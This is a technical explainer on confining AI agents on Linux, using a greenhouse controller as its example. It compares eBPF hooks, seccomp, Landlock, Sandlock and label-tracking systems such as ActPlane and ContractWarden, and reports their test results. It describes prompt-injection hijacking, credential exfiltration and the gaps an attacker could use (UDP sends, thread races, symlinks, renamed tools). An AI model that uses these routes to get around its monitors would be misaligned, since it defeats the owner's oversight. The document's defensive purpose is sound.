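The verifier does not check that the rule is the one the owner wanted. It accepts a program that allows every connection, or one that blocks the broker because it reads the bytes of an address in the wrong order. The proof depends on the verifier itself, which can have flaws, and on the kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. The verifier checks the arguments to these functions, but kernel developers have to make sure the functions themselves are safe.

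### Shared state in maps

Maps are storage that eBPF programs share with ordinary programs. *BPF maps*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists several types, including arrays and hash tables. eBPF programs read and write maps through kernel functions, and ordinary programs do so through a system call.

For the greenhouse, a small management program could create a hash table with two entries: the broker at 192.168.1.10, port 1883, and the upload site at 203.0.113.20, port 443. If the upload site's address changes, the management program replaces that entry. The new rule applies to the next connection, and nobody has to restart the agent or reload the eBPF program.

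Anyone with the privilege to update the map can add an attacker's address to it. The greenhouse agent should run under an ordinary account, because with full administrator rights it could edit the map or remove the rule.

### One denied connection

Suppose the agent runs a hijacked script outside the Wasm sandbox, and the script tries to send the credentials file to a server at 198.51.100.7.

The script first asks the kernel to create a socket. The program on the socket-creation hook returns 0, because the agent needs sockets for its normal work, and the script receives a number that refers to the new socket. The script then writes the server's address and port into its own memory and makes the `connect` system call, which passes the kernel the socket's number and the memory location of the address.

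The kernel copies the address into its own memory. Before it sends anything over the network, it runs the connect hook, which gives the eBPF program the socket and the kernel's copy of the address. The eBPF program checks whether the calling process belongs to the agent's control group, a set of processes that the kernel tracks together. Programs that the agent starts join the same group. The eBPF program returns 0 if the process is outside the group. The script is in the group, so the eBPF program looks up the address and port in the map, finds no entry and returns −EPERM.

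The kernel rejects the `connect` call before any packet leaves the board. Python reports the error to the script as a `PermissionError`, and the agent software adds this message to the model's input. The model may then try another command-line tool or a newly compiled program, but either one's `connect` call will reach the same hook and fail. When the agent connects to the broker, the lookup finds an entry, so the kernel allows the call.

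This rule also blocks the servers that translate names into addresses. The owner can store the upload site's address in the board's hosts file, but must update both the file and the map if the address changes. The rule also needs to cover IPv6, or a script could use it to get around an IPv4 list.

Checking only `connect` still leaves gaps. With UDP, which sends separate messages without first setting up a connection, a program can name the destination in the send call and never call `connect`. A process can also send over a connection that was already open when the rule took effect. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF system for agents that checks socket creation, connection and sending. In the paper's tests, the system blocked four different calls for sending data over an open connection in all 30 runs. It also keeps each new task from running until the task's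 rules are in place.

A program attached directly to the agent's control group doesn't need to check which process made the call. However, according to eBPF Docs, this reverses the meaning of the return value, so that 1 allows the operation and 0 denies it. A developer who moves a rule from one kind of attachment to the other without changing its return values could allow what the rule was meant to block.

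### Observing and denying

eBPF programs can also run at tracepoints, which are places where the kernel reports events for monitoring. A program on a tracepoint can record an event, but its return value does not stop the operation.

Vigil, a tool described in Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*, uses both LSM hooks and tracepoints. Its LSM programs run when a process opens a file, connects to an address or starts another program. They look up the file or address in a map of blocked items and return −EPERM if they find it. Its tracepoint programs keep a list of the agent's processes. Vigil adds the agent's process ID when the agent starts, adds any process that a listed one creates, and removes each process when it exits. This lets Vigil tell a Python process started by the agent from an unrelated one with the same name.

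The owner writes Vigil's rules in a profile that lists denied paths, allowed networks and allowed commands. The sample profile allows every IPv4 address, so the greenhouse owner would have to narrow the list to two addresses. Vigil's description lists no hook for sending, so a UDP message sent without calling `connect` would probably get through.

A monitor can also kill the process after observing an event, but this may be too late. A password fits in a single packet, which may have left the board before the monitor reads the event.

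Observation is still useful for writing rules. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, a security vendor's post, suggests moving an agent from observation to alerts and then to enforcement. The greenhouse owner could record a week of connections, find a forgotten time server, and allow it before turning on blocking. The owner should review the recorded list, because it would also include the connections of any attacker active that week.

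### Why the kernel's own objects are safer to check

For the denied connection, the hook checked the kernel's copy of the address. Checking the script's original copy would be weaker because the script can change it.

Suppose the script has two threads, which are parts of a process that run at the same time and share memory. The first calls `connect` with the broker's address. A monitoring program that runs at the start of the system call reads that address from the script's memory and approves it. The second thread then replaces it with the attacker's address, which the kernel copies and connects to. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The LSM hook avoids the race because it runs after the kernel has copied the address, and the script cannot change that copy.

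Checking files by name has a similar weakness. A script could make `/logs/today` a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The script could point the link to a log while the monitor checks the name, then switch it to the credentials before the kernel opens it. The LSM hook for opening files avoids this problem because it receives the file that the kernel found. ContractWarden identifies files by their storage device and inode, the kernel's record of a file. In 30 test runs, neither links nor renaming got around its rules.

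But a rule tied to an inode can become outdated. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and moving it into place. If the owner changed the broker password this way, a rule on the old credentials file would not cover the new one. A rule on the folder is safer, and ContractWarden supports this by checking up to 32 levels of folders above a file.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Loading an eBPF program on an LSM hook requires administrator privileges, which agent software often lacks and should not have. Linux also offers two controls that an ordinary process can apply to itself. The older one, seccomp, restricts which system calls the process may make.

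The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains how a process can restrict its own system calls. The process first gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting another program, then gives the kernel a filter, which is a small program in an older form of BPF. The kernel runs the filter at each system call. Based on the call's number and arguments, the filter can allow the call, return an error, log the call or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter. The process can add more filters but cannot remove any, and if their results differ, the kernel applies the most restrictive one.

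A filter cannot follow pointers into memory, which protects it from the two-thread attack but also prevents it from reading file names or network addresses. It can stop a process from creating internet sockets, because the socket type is a plain number in the arguments, but it cannot allow connections to the broker while blocking those to an attacker. According to the documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes. It mainly helps by limiting how much of the kernel, and so how many of its flaws, confined code can reach.

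System call numbers also depend on the calling convention. A 64-bit Arm kernel can often run 32-bit Arm programs, which use different numbers. A filter has to check the convention as well as the number, or a hijacked script could use a 32-bit program to make a call the filter was meant to block.

seccomp can also pass a decision to another process, called a supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the steps. The filter returns a "notify" result, and the kernel pauses the call and sends the supervisor its number and arguments. The supervisor can read the caller's memory, find the address or file name, and perform the operation itself. It then replies with a result or an error, or tells the kernel to continue the original call.

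The manual warns that this mechanism is not intended for enforcing security policy. If the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the arguments again from the caller's memory, and another thread may have changed them since the check.

### Restricting files and ports with Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security module that lets any process restrict its own access to files and network ports. In the procedure described in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a program lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as reading files or connecting over TCP. It then adds exceptions for particular folders and ports, and has the kernel enforce these rules. The kernel denies any listed action that no exception covers, but continues to allow kinds of action that the program did not list.

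Once the rules are in force, the process can add restrictions, up to the kernel's limit of 16 layers, but cannot remove any. Its child processes inherit the restrictions. This suits an agent that may be hijacked later, because the agent's own code cannot undo the limits. However, the owner has to restart the agent to give it access to a new folder.

Landlock rules can specify ports but not addresses. They can limit the greenhouse agent to ports 1883 and 443, but a script could still send the credentials to any web server that uses port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. UDP port rules are a recent addition, and Landlock does not limit UDP at all on kernels without them.

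Landlock's rules also don't apply to files that the process opened before it restricted itself. If the agent software opens the credentials file first, it can still read the file afterward, as can any child process that inherits the open handle. According to *Landlock* in the Linux kernel documentation, Landlock also cannot yet restrict some file operations, including changing a file's owner or permissions. Ordinary Linux permission checks still apply to these operations.

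Salaün recommends that programs check which features the kernel supports and use as many as possible. This keeps software working on older systems, but can leave it with weaker protection there. On a kernel without port rules, for example, a program would start normally with no Landlock limit on its connections. Software on an unattended device should at least report which limits are missing.

| | eBPF on LSM hooks | seccomp | Landlock |
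|---|---|---|---|
| Who can install it | An administrator or a process with special kernel privileges | Any process, for itself and its later children | Any process, for itself and its later children |
| What it can check | Files, sockets, addresses and programs, as the kernel holds them | The system call's number and numeric arguments | Folders, files and port numbers |
| Changes while running | An administrator can tighten or loosen rules | Only further restrictions | Only further restrictions |
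| Greenhouse network rule | Allows only the two destinations | Can block all internet sockets, but cannot choose between addresses | Allows the two ports on any server |

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a small supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines seccomp and Landlock to confine agent code without administrator rights. It turns restrictions known in advance into Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel enforces on its own. A supervisor handles only the decisions that depend on information known only at run time, such as the destination of a connection.

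For the greenhouse, the fixed rules would let a script read the system libraries and the log folder, write to a scratch folder, and open nothing else. To start the script, Sandlock creates a child process and applies the Landlock rules, then the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready before running the script. Sandlock also uses Landlock to stop confined code from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox, so a hijacked script can't kill the supervisor with a signal.

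If a network rule specified only TCP ports, Landlock could enforce it alone. The greenhouse rule specifies two destinations, so Sandlock sends each `connect` call to the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address from the script's memory and checks its copy against the list. For the server at 198.51.100.7, it returns an error. For the broker, it duplicates the script's socket and makes the connection itself, using the copied address. The kernel never continues the script's original call, so changing the address after the check has no effect.

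Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the address, so an attacker can't redirect the name to another server during the run. However, different websites can share an address, so the supervisor may approve a connection to a site that isn't permitted. Sandlock can also filter web requests by host, path and method through a local proxy. For encrypted traffic, the confined program must trust a certificate that lets the proxy read its requests.

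The supervisor cannot start a new program on the script's behalf in the same way, so it has to let that call continue. If the owner wants to inspect the new program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every process and thread that could change them. If it cannot freeze them all, it denies the call. Sandlock leaves file access rules to Landlock and never relies on the supervisor's reading of a file path to enforce them.

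The owner's software can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, it could allow network access while the agent downloads a weather forecast, then block it when a generated script starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names for this, because an attacker can rename a blocked tool or write a new one. The software that sets the rules must also be outside the model's control, which it was not in Monperrus's prototype.

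Sandlock can hold back a script's changes to files until the owner's software accepts or discards them. It cannot undo network messages, so discarding the file changes would not close a valve that the script had opened over the network.

Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space that a program requests, whether or not the program uses it. Wasmtime reserves 4 GiB at a time, so a limit of 512 MB would probably stop it before the script started. Wang and Zheng consider their limits sufficient for faulty code but recommend the kernel's control groups against deliberate attempts to exhaust memory.

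### What Wang and Zheng tested

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and Sandlock followed its rules in all of them. It blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders and allowed those inside. It refused a connection to an unlisted server and allowed one to a listed server. When two confined programs passed data through a pipe, only the one with permission could open the private folder. Sandlock also enforced limits of four processes and 64 MB of memory.

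These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not how well Sandlock withstands an attacker who looks for unusual system calls or tries to exploit the supervisor. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

In tests on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start time of a simple command. Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. Python, Node.js and two other development tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

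Redis, a database server, handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. This test shows little about how much the supervisor slows programs down, because most of the server's work did not pass through it. In a separate test, Wang and Zheng sent small messages between two confined programs, with the supervisor handling each send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Such a delay would not matter for a greenhouse agent that sends a few messages a minute, although the delay would probably be longer on a slower processor.

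### What the kernel has to support

Each control needs a recent enough kernel with the right options built in. The security modules also have to be active when the device starts.

| Control | Minimum Linux version | Build and boot settings | Administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | 3.5, or 5.0 with a supervisor | Filter support built in | Not needed |
| Landlock | 5.13 for files, 6.7 for TCP ports | Landlock built in and active at boot | Not needed |
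| eBPF on LSM hooks | 5.7 | BPF LSM built in and active at boot, usually with BTF | Usually needed |
| Sandlock | 6.12 | Landlock and seccomp | Not needed |

The kernel version alone can mislead, because support also depends on the processor. Vector Institute gives Linux 5.7 as Vigil's minimum, but 64-bit Arm kernels could not attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks until the 6.x series. Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7* dates Landlock's TCP port rules to that release. A board on Linux 6.1 could use Landlock to protect its credentials file but not to restrict TCP ports. Sandlock will not start on a kernel older than its minimum, so the owner has to decide in advance whether the agent may run without it.

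Many embedded Linux systems lack at least one of these features, largely because of how manufacturers build them. A manufacturer often starts from the chip supplier's kernel, which may be several years old, and keeps that version for the life of the product. To save storage and memory, it leaves out options that its own software does not use. BTF takes up space and needs extra tools at build time. Manufacturers had little reason to include these features in products designed before anyone planned to run an agent on them. The owner may also be unable to replace the kernel or change its startup settings if the manufacturer has locked them.

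On boards that do have the features, the `lsm=` startup option can also disable other security modules, because it replaces the kernel's default list of active ones. Vigil's instructions tell the owner to set it to `lsm=bpf`, which would leave out Landlock and AppArmor if the default list included them. To keep them, the owner has to list them along with `bpf`.

An owner can check what a board's kernel supports before choosing a sandbox. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` lists the active security modules, and `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` exists if the kernel includes BTF. Sandlock has a command that reports which of its features the kernel supports.

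If the kernel lacks eBPF on LSM hooks, the greenhouse owner may still be able to enforce the network rule. Some of these kernels support separate eBPF hooks that can deny a control group's connections. The ordinary Linux firewall can also limit a user account to the broker and the upload site, which works if the agent runs under its own account and cannot change the firewall.

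## Can kernel rules tell a permitted task from a forbidden one?

If a hijacked script can read the credentials file, the greenhouse's network rule cannot stop it from uploading the broker password in the daily summary. The script opens a file, connects to a permitted address and sends text, as the agent does every day.

The owner's rules are about tasks. They might allow the agent to upload a summary but never a password, to water only after checking the soil, or to change the schedule only when asked. The kernel handles requests to open a file, connect to an address or execute a program, so someone has to translate the owner's rules into those terms before a hook can enforce them.

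### How much of a task rule the kernel can check

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap using the instruction files that developers often keep in software projects to tell coding agents how to work. They split the files from 64 popular public projects into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. The rest described the project.

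| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the agent's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables over another |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several system events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

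The last three rows add up to the 83% of policies that concern observable system actions. Kernel hooks can't enforce all of these, because checking a file's contents requires other tools. ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' enforcement system, covers only the policies that depend on one or several events, which make up 45% of the total.

Many rules also leave out details that a hook needs. Of the 1,127 observable policies, 73.6% depend on context outside their own text. Most of these refer to something in the project, such as "the full test suite", without naming the command that runs it. Others depend on the current request, such as a rule against updating software without approval. Among policies that involve several events, 95% need such context. In the greenhouse, "check the soil before watering" likewise doesn't specify which program reads the soil sensor or which one opens the valve.

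Language models extracted and classified the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The shares come from coding projects, so a greenhouse owner's rules would probably divide differently. More of them would concern physical commands, which the kernel handles as messages to the broker. Commands to open a valve for four minutes or four hours use the same system calls and the same address.

### Following data with labels

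Information-flow control enforces rules about where data may go. The owner labels a source, such as the credentials file, and the system copies that label to every process and file the data may have reached.

Take this rule for the greenhouse: once a process has read the credentials file, neither it nor anything it writes to may reach the network. eBPF programs on the kernel's hooks can enforce it with four operations:

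- When a process reads a file, add the file's labels to the process.
- When a process writes a file, add the process's labels to the file.
- When a process starts a child, copy its labels to the child.
- When a process connects or sends, deny the operation if the process has the credentials label.

Suppose a hijacked script tries to hide the password's origin by passing it through a child process and a scratch file.

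| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Script A reads the credentials file | A gets the label |
| A starts a child process, B | B gets the label |
| B writes the password to `notes.txt` | The file gets the label |
| An hour later, the agent starts script C, which reads `notes.txt` | C gets the label |
| C tries to connect to the upload site | The kernel denies the connection |
| Script D, which has read only sensor logs, connects to the upload site | The kernel allows the connection |

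The address list alone would have let C connect, because the upload site is on it. A filter that searched outgoing text for the password might also have failed if B had encoded it. The label doesn't depend on what the data looks like, so encoding the password or renaming the file makes no difference.

ActPlane stores each object's labels as 64 bits, one per label. If a process with labels 0010 reads a file with labels 0001, the kernel combines them with a bitwise OR, giving the process labels 0011. The OR takes a single processor instruction, and the kernel doesn't have to search through past events.

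Labels let the kernel treat the same command differently depending on what happened before. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, and the system allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The system blocks this second upload because the report now has the inventory's label.

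ActPlane and ContractWarden, the system with send-stage checks from the previous section, both keep their labels in kernel memory, so restarting the board would erase the labels. If B wrote the password to `notes.txt` just before a power cut, the file would still exist afterwards but without its label. A greenhouse board that used labels would need to delete its scratch files at startup.

### When labels spread too far

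System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether any bytes from the first ended up in the second. To avoid missing a leak, these systems assume that some did, so labels also spread to harmless data.

Suppose the agent writes a script that searches the whole disk for the word "moisture". The search opens the credentials file, finds no match, and still gets the label. It sends its results through a pipe to the agent software, which then gets the label too. The agent software can no longer connect to the broker, so the watering stops. An attacker could cause this by planting an instruction to run such a search.

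Sistla and colleagues saw the same problem in tests. Their system, Tether, blocked 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because a command had read secret or sensitive files, for instance while searching the whole disk. They consider this a fundamental limit of monitoring system calls. Another 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not requested but an owner might want to know about, such as changes to the list of user accounts during a software installation.

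The greenhouse rule would also block the job it is meant to protect, because the agent software must read the credentials file to log in to the broker, and reading that file cuts off its access to the broker. The owner could move the login to a small separate service that the rule does not cover. For generated scripts, which never need the credentials, denying access to the file is simpler, because a search that cannot open the file does not pick up its label. Labels are more useful for data that a script must read but should not send, such as a customer's delivery schedule.

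A process normally keeps its labels for as long as it runs, because a hijacked process could otherwise remove its own. Removing a label safely is called declassification and requires a trusted party. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels. In ContractWarden, ordinary tasks cannot clear labels, and a process that has already lost network access does not regain it when the owner deletes the rule.

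Tether reduces over-spreading by distinguishing more kinds of operation. For example, when an agent copies a file without displaying it, Tether labels the copy but not the agent. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a temporary layer over the disk, records its system calls, and holds its network requests in a local proxy. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows them. The prototype records system calls with strace, a debugging tool that slows programs considerably. Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF as a faster replacement.

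In tests on two sets of recorded coding-agent runs, Tether stopped all 344 attacks but wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the error rates on unfamiliar tasks may be higher. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require checking content, which no system of this kind can do. One example is a harmful change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

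### ActPlane's two levels of rules

Most rules need context, so Zheng and colleagues have a coding agent write them. The agent has already read the project and can identify the command that runs the tests. It writes the rules in a short language provided by ActPlane, which translates them into tables and enforces them with eBPF programs in the kernel.

Each rule names a source, an operation and an effect. The effect can be to block the operation before it happens, kill the process afterward, or only notify the agent. A rule can also depend on the order of events. For example, one rule kills a process that commits code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. A similar greenhouse rule could stop the valve program unless the soil-reading program had finished successfully since the last change to the schedule.

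An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, especially after a hijacking. In ActPlane, a privileged process therefore loads the owner's rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them. The agent can later add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an earlier rule, even indirectly, such as by creating a label that would satisfy an exception in the owner's rule. If an attacker controls the agent from the start, the agent might not add any rules, but the owner's rules still apply.

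Each rule can include an explanation, which the agent software passes to the model when the rule takes effect. A coding agent might learn that it has to run the tests first, whereas an ordinary kernel denial would return only "operation not permitted".

Zheng and colleagues exclude file contents, attacks on the kernel, attackers with the privilege to change eBPF programs, and side channels (indirect signals such as timing). Rules based on program names are also easy to get around, as with Sandlock. A script could send the valve message through a Python library instead of the valve program, though a rule on connections to the broker would catch it.

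### How ActPlane performed

The main test used 38 rules from the study. For each rule, a coding agent produced two runs that complied and three that broke it, which gave 76 compliant runs and 114 violations. Some violations used a direct tool call, some ran inside a script, and some were hidden in a file whose purpose looked harmless. Zheng and colleagues counted a violation as resolved if a language model judged that the system caught it and the agent then tried to comply.

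| Method | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that checks each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three separate methods, and 3.2 times as many as their own system without explanations.

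The version without explanations caught nearly as many violations as the full system (75.4% against 77.2%), but the agent usually failed to comply afterwards. Explanations are more useful for an agent that has made a mistake than for a hijacked one, whose compliance the owner cannot count on. The share of violations caught is therefore the better measure of protection against hijacking, and the three separate methods caught only 34–40%. They caught almost none of the hidden violations, because the forbidden action happened inside a program after the tool call had passed inspection.

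ActPlane still missed more than a fifth of the violations. Many of the translated rules were too narrow. After a model revised the rules using the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same runs. When a model translated all 607 suitable policies from the study, two-thirds of the resulting rule clauses only notified the agent of a violation instead of preventing it.

A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempt or instruct an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of them, or 74%. The remaining 28 included harmful chat messages, unsafe text in files, and changes inside other services that its hooks did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of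 the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

Before the agent started, a model wrote the rules for this test from each task's description, which often included the dangerous file or command. The owner of a greenhouse agent would not have that help against an instruction hidden in a sensor log, because the morning task would be only to average the readings. The owner would have to write the rule about credentials in advance.

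In speed tests with up to 100 rules, ActPlane added between 1.9% to the running time when replaying an agent's tool calls and 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly opens files and starts processes. No rule took effect during these tests, so the results don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

### Contracts that a person confirms

In ContractWarden, the owner lists the files and folders that matter, and a model may suggest one of three settings for each. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no egress" lets a process read the file but then cuts the process off from the network. A person confirms every setting before the task starts, so the agent doesn't make the final decision.

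For the greenhouse, the sensor logs would need "allow", because their averages go into the uploaded summary. The credentials file would get "deny" for scripts, and the delivery schedule would get "no egress". These three settings are easier for an owner to review than a page of rules, but they are much less expressive than ActPlane's language. A contract cannot require a soil check before watering, and a process with the "no egress" label cannot connect even to the local broker.

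Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. The label followed data through child processes, ordinary files, pipes and local sockets. It did not spread from a labelled child to its parent merely because the child exited.

Cui and colleagues also tested an earlier version of ActPlane once on each property. It passed nine, failed three and partly met four. It did not support two others and handled the last one differently. It had no check at the moment of sending and did not follow data through local sockets. They chose the properties to match ContractWarden's aims, and none covers the ordering rules that ActPlane was built for. The gaps still matter for a hijacked script, which could connect to the upload site before reading the credentials.

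The two teams' speed measurements differ widely. On programs that mostly opened and read files, Cui and colleagues found that ActPlane added 33–61% to the running time in a virtual machine and 137–179% on a physical one, compared with 12–13% and 36–62% for ContractWarden. Monitoring slows programs of this kind the most, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model. Neither set of percentages would apply directly to a small board.

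A contract also depends on the person who confirms it. If the owner forgets to list a backup copy of the credentials file, ContractWarden does not protect that copy. Cui and colleagues did not study how well people choose settings or whether they eventually stop reading the suggestions, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did with permission prompts.

### A formal model of permissions

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent will eventually turn malicious. It describes the system mathematically so that a program can check a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it.

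The model has entities, such as files, processes and sockets, and three scopes: the sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent, and the monitor that watches both. For each entity *e*, every scope has a set of permissions *P*. One basic policy requires that

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor).

A script may never have a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent may never have one that the monitor lacks. These permissions are to read, write, append, and refer to an entity without seeing its contents. Execution is also restricted, but in the reverse order, because a more trusted scope should run less foreign code. An automatic solver checks a proposed configuration against such policies and reports conflicts. For example, it would report an error if the owner accidentally let scripts write to the schedule while the agent could only read it.

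A rule can also depend on time. For a sensitive file *f* and an outgoing socket *s*, Lu and colleagues write

Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent)).

The box means "at all later times", so once the agent has read the file at time *t*, it may never again write to the socket. This rule resembles the greenhouse label, but it treats the whole agent as one unit, so a single sensitive read would cut the agent off from the network for every later task, including watering. With the permission to refer to a file without reading it, the agent could avoid this by telling another component which credentials to use.

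A compiler then translates the permissions into rules for system calls. Reading a file can involve several different calls. A single call can also need more than one permission: `sendfile`, which copies a file straight to a socket, needs permission to read the file and to write to the socket. eBPF programs check each call as it begins. The agent runs on gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel.

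The solver can show that a configuration agrees with the written policies, but not that the enforcement works. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor has no flaws, though they acknowledge that no software is flawless. Their programs run at a tracepoint, which cannot refuse a call by itself, and the paper does not explain how a failed check blocks the call. It also reports no tests of security or speed, so ClawLess is better evidence for how to write a policy than for how well that policy would be enforced.

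### Tests on desktops, not edge devices

None of these results comes from an edge device. Zheng and colleagues used a 24-core desktop processor and 125 gigabytes of memory. Their study and main test covered coding, and their safety benchmark covered office and personal-assistant work. Sistla and colleagues replayed coding and system-administration tasks. Cui and colleagues used a virtual machine and a 32-thread computer, and measured speed with file operations instead of a working agent.

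Labels spread the same way on any processor, so the credentials rule should behave the same on an Arm board whose kernel has the necessary hooks. The rates of missed violations and false alarms are less likely to stay the same. A greenhouse agent repeats a few simple jobs, so its rules should be easier to write than a coding agent's. But its most important actions are messages to physical devices, and none of the tests measured how well kernel rules control those.

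### Whether the kernel can judge context

Errico (2026) argues in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that kernel monitoring alone cannot secure an agent. AARM is a proposed specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they happen. It compares checks in the kernel with checks at a gateway between the agent and its tools, inside the agent software, and inside a vendor's service. Errico rates kernel checks as the hardest to bypass, but says they have no access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning.

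Some actions, such as connecting to a known malicious server, are wrong in any context, and the kernel can block them. Whether other actions are wrong depends on what the user asked for. An agent should delete last year's logs if the greenhouse owner asks it to, but a hijacked agent that deletes the same files to hide a fault makes identical system calls. Errico therefore does not allow a product that relies only on kernel monitoring to claim compliance with AARM, and recommends using the kernel as a backstop for other checks.

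ActPlane and ContractWarden can connect a read of a sensitive file with a later send, once someone has labeled the sensitive files. Errico therefore goes too far in writing that the kernel cannot detect this pattern without information from the application. The argument about the user's wishes still holds. A label can stop the delivery schedule from leaving the board, but it doesn't show whether the owner has just asked the agent to send it to a driver. AARM is also one independent author's specification, with no tests of how well the recommended combination works.

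Checks above the kernel have the opposite weakness. A gateway can inspect a request to run a script, but the request may not show what the script will do. Once running, the script can open files and start other programs without sending another request through the gateway. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews proposed actions. By default, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks but missed those hidden inside scripts. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether's 4.7%, but caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

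*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes using both kinds of check in sequence. Before a tool starts, a task-level check uses the agent's identity, the source of its input and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted actions. eBPF programs then enforce the list on the tool and every process it starts, so the tool cannot exceed it by starting another program. The kernel can enforce the list without interpreting the task.

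The kernel would enforce a list of permissions even if the list were wrong. If the task check relies on a model that has read a poisoned sensor log, the attacker may be able to influence the list. A greenhouse has few enough jobs for the owner to write the lists in advance. The averaging script could be allowed to read the logs but not use the network, while the upload program could be allowed to read the finished summary and connect to one address. The agent software would choose the list by the name of the scheduled job, without using the model.

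## Which parts of an agent belong inside which layer?

The greenhouse owner can confine only the generated code, each tool, or the whole agent. Each choice leaves different code outside the sandbox, and an attacker who controls that code does not need to break out.

### Confining only the generated code

*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes ToolPro, a system in which an agent writes one Rust program for a whole task instead of requesting each operation separately. The agent sends the program to the server that offers the service. The server compiles it to Wasm and runs it without access to files or the network. The program can act on the service only through a single host function, which takes an operation's name, its arguments, and a READ or WRITE label. The server checks that the label matches the operation's declared effect before making the call.

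The labels prevent a program from repeating an action by accident. Suppose a greenhouse script waters bed 1 and then crashes before it reaches bed 2. If the system repaired the script and ran it again, bed 1 would get water twice. ToolPro keeps a list of completed WRITE calls, and on the second run it returns the stored result for bed 1 without sending the command again. If the repaired script changes the order or arguments of the completed calls, ToolPro abandons the program and has the agent make its calls one at a time.

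These direct calls bypass the Wasm sandbox, and ToolPro also uses them when it expects them to be faster. It estimates the time a program would save as

(N − 1) × (T_RTT + T_DEC) − T_BUILD,

where N is the number of calls, T_RTT is the network round trip, T_DEC is the time needed to choose each call, and T_BUILD is the time needed to write, compile and repair the program. If the result is not positive, the agent calls the service directly. In a test with eight calls and a round trip of 1 millisecond, direct calls took 14.5 seconds and a program took 15.5. With a round trip of one second, direct calls took 22.5 seconds and a program took 16.5. The greenhouse board and its broker are on the same local network, so a rule that picks the faster method could often pick the unconfined one.

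Liu and colleagues designed ToolPro mainly for efficiency. In tests on cloud servers, it reduced total time by up to 53.4% and the data sent by the client by up to 96.1%, compared with an agent that planned every call separately. They report no tests with hostile programs. An owner who wanted ToolPro's confinement would have to turn off direct calls. Even then, a hijacked agent could write a program that used any operation the service offered.

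### Confining each tool

IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, runs each of its own tools as a separate Wasm component. IronClaw's interface file for version 0.4.0 lists everything a tool can import: functions to write log messages, read the time, read workspace files, make web requests, call other tools, and check whether a named secret exists. Most of these functions need a separate grant.

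Suppose a weather tool needs a key for a forecast service. The tool can check whether the key exists, but it has no function that returns the key's value. When the tool makes a web request, the host checks the address against the tool's list of allowed addresses, adds the key, and sends the request. The host scans the reply for leaked secrets before returning it to the tool. A faulty weather tool therefore can't print the key, but it can still use the key in requests to any address on its list.

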